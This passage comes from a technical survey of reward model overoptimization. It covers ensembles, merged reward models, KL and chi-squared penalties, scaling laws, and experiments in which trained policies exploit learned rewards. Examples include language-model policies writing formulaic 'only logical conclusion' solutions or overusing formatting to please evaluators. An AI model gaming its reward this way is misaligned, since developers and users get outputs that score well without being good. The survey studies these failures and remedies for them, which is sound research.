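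- **Bayesian linear head:** the method described earlier, which acts like an unlimited ensemble of linear heads.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested it on a public benchmark. For the ranking score described earlier, they counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals did not overlap.

No method always scored highest, although the Bayesian head usually did. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head both depended heavily on the starting model because neither can change the embedding.

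Larger models generally did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. One head ensemble's confidence bounds became much less reliable at 32 billion parameters. The adapter and dropout methods required too much compute to run above 4 billion parameters, so the results for larger models cover only methods with a frozen embedding.

The study leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of training a policy. Its results help in choosing a starting model, but a method that ranks benchmark pairs correctly and with high confidence can still assign too little uncertainty to the responses a policy generates after long optimization.

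### A panel of different language models

Combining models from different developers is a natural remedy if similarity is the problem. Rentschler and Roberts tried this on grade-school math problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They asked a language model whether each solution was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The evaluators had no preference labels to learn from, but the policy could exploit their errors in the same way.

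Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with the policy's own model as the evaluator. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, making empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion and repeating the final result.

The researchers then used four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, which already penalizes a low score from any one evaluator fairly strongly. If one evaluator gives "Yes" a 1% chance, the average falls by about 1.15. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

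A small amount of outside evidence worked better. When the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. These results fit Afrin and Shihab's finding that detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, and they suggest that a few trusted answers can help more than three additional evaluators, at least for problems that have a correct answer.

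### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

A full ensemble of four reward models takes about four times as long to score a response as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shortens this time by putting three linear heads on one shared network. In its experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, training on a single reward first raised the gold score and then lowered it. Using three heads reduced this overoptimization.

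Another approach is to merge the members into one network by averaging their weights. The earlier WARM method does this with separately trained reward models. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead copies part of each layer into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, while a learned router chooses among the other seven. After training on preferences, the method merges the experts into a single network of the original size, using 1,000 comparisons to set how much weight each of the seven routed experts gets.

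On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged network took 382 milliseconds to score a batch, the same as an ordinary reward model. An ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds. Training the merged network took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble. During reinforcement learning, the better merged versions generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and WARM, but their scores still declined after peaking.

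The merged models' advantage over ensembles is less clear when the trained policies are compared directly. With another language model as judge, the best merged version's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble mean, tied 60.4% and lost 17.6%. A version that used fewer experts per token during training lost more often than it won. All of these reward models were weak. On a set of comparisons about helpfulness, the single model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged version was right 57.6%.

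Merging reward models by averaging their weights may keep some of the benefit of averaging their scores, although the two are not equivalent for nonlinear networks. But a merged model outputs only one score, so it has no spread of scores to indicate uncertainty. Steering an optimizer away from uncertain states then requires another source of uncertainty estimates.

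## How optimizers reach the unlabeled region

Optimizers often reach the unlabeled region just by searching for high scores. A state can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. The largest errors tend to occur where there are no labels, so a wide search tends to end there.

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Suppose each candidate's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. True rewards have variance s² and errors have variance e². The expected true reward of a candidate that scores c is then

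E[true reward | score = c] = c × s² / (s² + e²),

and the rest of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula. The errors average zero across all candidates, but choosing the highest score favors candidates with positive errors.

Now let s = 1, and suppose an optimizer chooses among 1,000 candidates. Of these, 990 resemble labeled states and have errors with standard deviation 0.3. The other 10 lie outside the support and have errors with standard deviation 3.

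- **Ordinary candidates:** the best of the 990 scores about 3.4 on average. About 92% of that is real, for a true reward of 3.1.
- **Off-support candidates:** the best of the 10 scores about 4.9. Only 10% of that is real, for a true reward of 0.5.

The off-support group makes up 1% of the candidates but supplies the winner about 78% of the time. Keeping its share at 1% and changing the number of candidates gives these averages:

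| Candidates | Winner is off-support | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with ordinary candidates only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 21% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 5.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 7.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, the score rises while the true reward falls, which is overoptimization. The true reward falls because the errors are much larger for some candidates than for others. If all the errors had the same variance, the true reward in the formula would rise steadily with the score. Beyond 10,000 candidates, the true reward slowly rises again because even a very noisy score carries some information, but getting back to 2.0 would take hundreds of billions of candidates.

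### How far each optimizer can move

Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that the reference policy already produces, and it makes any response at most n times as likely. Researchers usually give its KL divergence from the reference policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. That is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. At large n, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many candidates.

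Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples, as with long texts. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly uses the formula as a bound when relating best-of-n sampling to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

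The best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ, called the exponentially tilted policy, multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/τ) and rescales them. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the reference policy finds two outputs equally likely, only their proxy rewards determine which one the optimized policy prefers. With τ = 0.1, overestimating a response's reward by 1 point multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and overestimating it by 2 points multiplies them by about 485 million. Best-of-n sampling is more limited, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n.

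In the example with 1% off-support candidates, a tilted policy with τ = 1 draws 46% of its outputs from that group. Its divergence is 4.1 nats and its average true reward is 1.0. Without the off-support group, the average true reward at the same divergence would be 2.7.

In practice, training approaches the tilted policy through many small updates, each applied to the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the true reward and to overoptimize. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. Some changes to a policy increase it without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

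Reinforcement learning can also make a rare behavior common and then build on it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) optimized small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models, using two larger reward models as the gold standard. After 600 reinforcement learning steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward leveled off and barely declined, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

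They also edited the responses to remove particular habits, then rescored them. For a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward at the end of training but none early on. Best-of-n sampling from the same starting policy, with n up to 256, gained no unearned reward from formatting. The policy had learned during training to use formatting that the reward model overvalued.

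### The same search with different model classes

How far an optimizer goes also depends on how the reward model extrapolates. Suppose the kitchen robot's reference policy produces trips whose speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 meters per second and a standard deviation of 0.15. Nearly all of these speeds lie within the labeled range of 0.2 to 1. Consider three reward models from the earlier examples:

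- **Linear:** the reward rises by 2 points per meter per second.
- **Tree:** the best box contains every speed above 0.7 and scores 1 point more than the rest.
- **Gaussian process:** the length scale is 0.5, and the labels compare trips at 0.5 and 1 meter per second.

These are the average speeds that three optimizers choose, in meters per second. The planner tries speeds spread evenly from 0 to 3.

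| Reward model | Best of 1,000 | KL penalty with τ = 0.03 | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1.09 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Tree | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.85 |
| Gaussian process | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.27 |

With the linear model, each optimizer goes as far as it can. The KL-penalized policy moves 10 standard deviations from the reference mean, a KL divergence of 50 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10²² candidates to reach the same divergence. A ReLU network also extrapolates linearly, but how far the optimizer moves depends on the network's slope. With the two-unit network described earlier, whose slope is 0.5 at high speeds, the KL-penalized policy would average only 1.0 meter per second.

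When the reward model is a tree, best-of-n sampling and the KL-penalized policy mostly choose familiar speeds, because within the tree's best box they choose speeds in the same proportions as the reference policy. The planner doesn't follow those proportions, and 87% of the speeds it might choose are faster than any labeled trip.

The Gaussian process limits all three optimizers, because its reward peaks at 1.27 meters per second, just outside the labeled range.

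### When a KL penalty fails

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty bounds how much a policy changes but not in which direction. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, contrary to the usual hope, a policy can stay close to the reference and still greatly exploit the reward model if the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

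Suppose a response from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of a proxy-reward error above t. A new policy differs only in raising that chance to 10/t. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points, because it gains more than t points about 10/t of the time. With t = 1,000, 1% of its responses have such an error, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1 million, one in 100,000 does, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. As t grows, the KL penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at about 10 points or more. If the errors are independent of quality, the extreme responses are no better than average, so the true reward doesn't improve.

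This can't happen with normal errors. With a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require about 5t nats, which grows as the errors become more extreme.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The reason seems to be that the factor exp(r/τ) in the tilted policy's formula splits into exp(true reward/τ) × exp(error/τ). If the two are independent and the average of exp(error/τ) is finite, the policy favors good responses exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. In the example with off-support candidates, the tilted policy's true reward therefore keeps rising as τ falls, although the large errors increase the divergence needed for each gain.

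To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the two reward models gave ambiguous results on random tokens. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored about 2 points above average, but it was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

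These results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. For example, if the model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, those responses get the highest scores, even if the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. They also can't rule out that Gao's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

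The model class affects the tails of the score distribution. A tree, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and a linear layer on a normalized embedding all have bounded scores, which can't be heavy-tailed. A linear model on unnormalized features has heavy-tailed scores if its features are heavy-tailed.

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

A chi-squared penalty makes it much more expensive to produce responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The divergence is

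χ² = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1,

where the average is over the new policy's outputs. If the new policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the ratio inside this average is 1,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which is only 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with t = 1,000 has a χ² of about 100,000, and the one with t = 1 million has a χ² of about 100 million. The KL divergence had fallen between these two policies, but χ² rises a thousandfold.

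This divergence also turns accuracy on the reference policy's outputs into a guarantee for the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π_ref.

If the root-mean-square error is 0.3 and χ² is 8, the new policy's average error is at most 0.9. There is no such guarantee if the new policy produces anything the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

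Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out harm.

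Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same idea to sampling. Best-of-n can make a response n times as likely, so its average error can grow to √n times the root-mean-square error. They construct cases where the loss grows at nearly this rate. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An overestimate then raises a response's probability linearly rather than exponentially. Their algorithm approximates this policy by drawing candidates and accepting each with a probability based on that factor. On a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy with best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, but with their method it didn't decline.

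*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting one of these divergences also limits the gain in proxy reward, whereas limiting KL does not. The paper also shows that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe failure. If the probability of a reward above x falls like exp(−x^θ), the expected highest reward among n samples grows only like (log n)^(1/θ).

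Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. For an agent that acts repeatedly, they argue that the penalty should compare the states and actions that each policy actually encounters, rather than its choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

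| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on choices | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
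| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The last two columns don't apply to the chatbot, because it gives a single response, which makes the two kinds of penalty the same. In the glucose simulation, comparing states and actions mattered far more than replacing KL with χ². The chatbot's gain from χ² was small. The figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method by its true reward, which engineers normally can't see. The χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which should help when engineers can't tune it this way. Only the chatbot experiment used a reward model learned from preferences.

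All of these penalties limit how far the policy moves. Conservative methods can instead lower the reward of uncertain states directly.

### The first scaling laws

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held out 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

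With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the damage from further optimization, and both differ by method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

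Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β fell as the model grew. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. The data were too irregular to fit a formula for the effect of the number of labels.

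A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that independent noise explains part of the gap between proxy and gold reward from the start of optimization, while errors outside the training distribution mostly explain β. On that reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they extrapolate better.

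### How much optimization the labels support

Aouad and colleagues supply the missing formula for the number of labels. For M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, they find that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Their proof uses the model described earlier, in which response rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They add p, the chance that any given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), because two limits apply:

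1. **Divergence.** The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its choices have a normal reward distribution. Moving K nats away from such a distribution can raise its mean by at most σ√(2K).
2. **Labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer a given prompt. By the independence argument, other responses offer no expected gain. The best that a policy can do is pick the best labeled response, and the expected maximum of that many normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

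They also show that a policy can come close to these limits. If judges compare every pair among √(2M) responses, the labels determine the responses' order, and the policy can pick the best one that fits the prompt. For large M and K, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

The returns on additional comparisons diminish quickly. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by 24%, and doubling that to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%.

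To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They paired 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons, and trained the proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. For each trained proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

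For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimizer, √log M explained 94.7% to 99.2%. The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. With the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well, and the tests clearly favored √log M only with the larger proxies and noiseless labels.

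The fit is surprising because the test prompts were new, so almost every response the proxies scored was unlabeled. If rewards were independent, the gain would have been zero, so the networks must have generalized from labeled responses to unlabeled ones. The theory roughly represents this generalization with p but doesn't explain where it comes from.

Aouad and colleagues tested tilted policies by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses, without training a policy. Neither optimizer could produce a response outside that sample, so the results don't cover behavior that a policy learns only during reinforcement learning.

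They recommend optimizing to a divergence of about log(pM), where pM is the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller divergence would waste some of the labels, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, this makes n roughly proportional to pM, so twice as many labels support twice as many candidates. But doubling n adds only 0.69 nats of divergence, while reinforcement learning can use tens of nats.

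In the theory, an ideal proxy gives every response its expected reward given the labels. Unlabeled responses therefore keep their prior value, and optimizing beyond that point neither raises nor lowers the true reward. The true reward falls only if the proxy scores some responses above their expected reward, as a linear model does when it extends a trend too far. The right stopping point therefore depends on the model class as well as on M, and since nobody knows p in advance, engineers have to find that stopping point by checking the optimized outputs.

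## Exploitation observed in experiments

Bad extrapolation can cause overoptimization, but so can other faults. Suppose the kitchen robot ends up carrying cups so fast that they spill. Any of these causes would produce the same behavior:

- **Extrapolation error.** Judges were right to prefer faster trips up to 1 meter per second, and the reward model continued that trend to speeds that nobody had labeled.
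- **A wrong rule inside the support.** Some labeled trips did spill, but the reward model has no input for spilled liquid, so it misjudges trips much like the labeled ones.
- **Mistaken labels.** The camera missed the spills, so judges preferred trips that made a mess. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward spilling.

Labels on faster trips would correct an extrapolation error but do little about a missing input or a badly placed camera. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to measure the reward model's error both on labeled states and on states the optimized policy visits, but few experiments do both. The causes can also combine, because a small error inside the support of the labeled data can grow into a large one outside it.

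### Frozen reward models in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games. The reward model was a small convolutional network that read four consecutive frames with the score blanked out. In most experiments, a simulated judge compared 1.7-second clips by their game score. The largest labeling schedule provided 6,800 labels over 50 million training steps, and new clips came from the current agent throughout.

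The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The published training curves, one run per game, show the predicted reward rising while the game score collapses.

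Mistaken labels can't explain this, because the simulated judge followed the game score. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing. The learned reward generally matched the game score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If the reward arrives slightly before the player scores, for example, an agent might gain more by repeatedly approaching a scoring move than by completing it. The reward model would then have learned a wrong rule within the support of its training data. The paper doesn't measure how far the exploiting agents strayed from the labeled clips, so this well-known case isn't clear evidence of extrapolation error.

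*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains why the same problem is less serious when labeling continues during training. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's behavior, judges see it and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although the score sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training, especially when labels were noisy. The frozen tree in the lunar landing task failed in a similar way, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

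### Reward models that trained only one agent well

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes a frozen reward model fail. They call the original agent the sampler, because its behavior supplies the clips for labeling, and the new agent the relearner. A simulated judge labeled the clips in all their experiments.

Their first task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labeling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they trained ten reward models and five relearners per reward model. Training the sampler longer improved its performance but led to worse relearners.

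The likely reason is that a well-trained sampler provides mostly clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from poor running to good. A new agent starts with random movements and needs guidance through that transition. The unfamiliar states were clumsy rather than extreme, so poor guidance may explain the result better than a search for inflated scores. McKinney and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect in a small gridworld.

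They describe the true reward in HalfCheetah as essentially linear in the reward model's inputs. A linear reward model might therefore have extrapolated correctly from clips of good running alone, but the experiment used only neural networks.

The gridworld has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the labels barely covered the outer room. The researchers computed the relearner's policy directly from the reward model, which rules out a failure of reinforcement learning. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well with either type of reward model.

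This is the clearest case of extrapolation error in these experiments. The reward network has a separate input for each cell of the grid, so the reward it predicts for a cell the agent never visits depends heavily on the random starting weights. Some unvisited cells get high rewards by chance, and if one of them outscores the whole inner room, the best plan under the learned reward is to go there. Averaging five networks makes these errors smaller because they are random and partly cancel.

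### Irrelevant inputs in robot control

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a reward model under favorable conditions. They took 324 recordings of an expert policy disturbed by varying amounts of random action and labeled all 52,326 pairs according to the true reward. The reward model, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and an activation similar to ReLU, ranked 93% to 98% of held-out pairs correctly.

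The three tasks were to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, to feed a person with a spoon and to scratch an itch on a person's arm. These are averages over three runs:

| Task | Policy trained on | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
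| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the reward model scored the policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded at finding high predicted reward, and the problem was in the reward model.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Joint speed has no effect on the true reward, but the two had a slight positive correlation in the recordings. The reward model therefore learned a small positive slope for speed and predicted a large reward for spinning. This error was already present within the range of speeds in the recordings, but it became serious only when the network continued the slope far beyond that range.

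In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in one direction. Its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. A straight line makes the same error when it is fitted to the first three points of a curve that later bends down.

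Tien and colleagues then removed distractors, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the labeled data from the policy's behavior and used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two. For scratching, removing distractors lowered this divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. For feeding, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0 and the policy did not improve, because the reward model misused a relevant input, the direction of the spoon.

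The scratching policy failed even without distractors. It succeeded much more often when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The reward model's original inputs were enough to compute this, but the network didn't learn to combine them from comparisons.

The failure was milder in a fourth task, HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the poor policy trained on it above a good one. With 52,326, it scored the good policy much higher, and the remaining failure was in reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah's true reward depends mostly on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

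### Error on labeled states and on visited states

Tien and colleagues also measured the reward models' errors directly, using a distance between reward functions called EPIC. The distance is 0 when two functions differ only in ways that don't affect the best policy. They computed each reward model's distance from the true reward twice, once on the labeled data and once on states from policy training. The policy data differ between experiments, so the figures are comparable only within each pair of rows:

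| What varied | Reward model | Distance on labeled data | Distance on policy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network size | Layers of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Network size | Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels | Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels | Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Inputs | Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Inputs | Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the labeled data but farther from it on the policy data, as we would expect from extrapolation error. Larger networks did steadily improve the policy in one case, the feeding task with the most comparisons. In the reaching task, the policy got better and then worse as the network grew.

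Hiding the food from the reward model instead made it learn a wrong rule inside the support. Its distance from the true reward was already large on the labeled data. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could see the food. The policy's own inability to see the food doesn't explain this failure, because a policy trained on the true reward couldn't see it either and succeeded 99% of the time.

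The noisy labels came from a simulated judge whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. This hardly affected accuracy on held-out pairs but greatly worsened the policies. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data. The EPIC distances suggest that the noise harmed the reward model mostly outside the labeled region, perhaps because the network used irrelevant inputs to fit the few wrong labels. But the differences in these distances are small, and they were measured only for the feeding task.

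Adding new preference labels during training did not fix these reward models. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues compared 10 new trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with the original recordings, then continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's held-out error stayed very low. This conflicts with the more encouraging Atari result, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why.

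### Judges who wanted something else

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their Atari experiments with human judges, whose mistaken labels caused the third kind of failure. In Pong and Breakout, the judge prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although deaths don't lower the game score, and the resulting agent was passive.

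Both people were trying to guide the agent toward good play, and their labels accurately recorded what they liked in each clip. The labels count as mistaken only when compared with the game score, which served as the true reward. A reward model that predicted these labels more accurately would have reproduced the problem more closely.

The human labelers also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. When the researchers gave the simulated judge similar error rates, performance fell only slightly in most games but substantially in Montezuma's Revenge. Few clips in that game contain any reward, so there are few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

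### Reward models in a changed environment

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) avoided the problem of labels by fitting networks to the true rewards that an expert policy received. In one gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block, which appeared in either of two corners. The network took the frames before and after each move as input.

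The researchers checked which pixels affected the output and guessed that the network had learned to give 1 if no goal is visible after the move, and 0 otherwise. This rule works because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Tests on handmade frames supported the guess. The output was close to 1 when the frame had no goal and close to 0 when it had two goals, one of them under the agent. Frames with many goals got a large negative reward.

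Michaud and colleagues then used the same reward model in a gridworld with goals in both corners. It now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Both values were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored highest, so agents trained on them did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers also describe a world with an object that deletes all the goals, where the model would fail badly, but they didn't build it.

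Something similar happened in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network responded mostly to the score display. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier and reduced the return of an agent trained on it from 712 to 540. But the return of an agent trained on the true reward fell proportionally more, from 1,746 to 934. A large error on unfamiliar states therefore leads to exploitation only if it changes which behavior gets the highest predicted reward.

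Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built gridworlds where that does happen. In one, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal past a row of lava. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. When an agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water looks like a sign of success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. The reward models were Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight. Even so, when the comparisons were chosen randomly, some models learned to reward the calm water instead of the goal. As a result, the agents' average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five random seeds. The paper's own method of choosing comparisons raised the average return to 17.7 ± 2.0.

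### Length and other surface features in language models

Length is the surface feature researchers have studied most. No ensemble in the experiments described earlier prevented exploitation through longer summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that small models are especially prone to rely on length. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, and measured how well the length of a DPO model's own responses predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger two. It also explained more when training kept the policy close to the reference policy.

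Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, extrapolates more strongly from simple features. They measured how closely reward tracks length, which doesn't establish whether the responses were longer than the labeled ones. Adding a length penalty to training didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the models were probably exploiting other features too.

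The same paper isolates extrapolation error in a much simpler setting. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives equal probability. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody labels C. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimizes the DPO loss, even one that almost always answers C. The researchers also trained a small network with each of the three methods on a single comparison between two action sequences. In every case, the network moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

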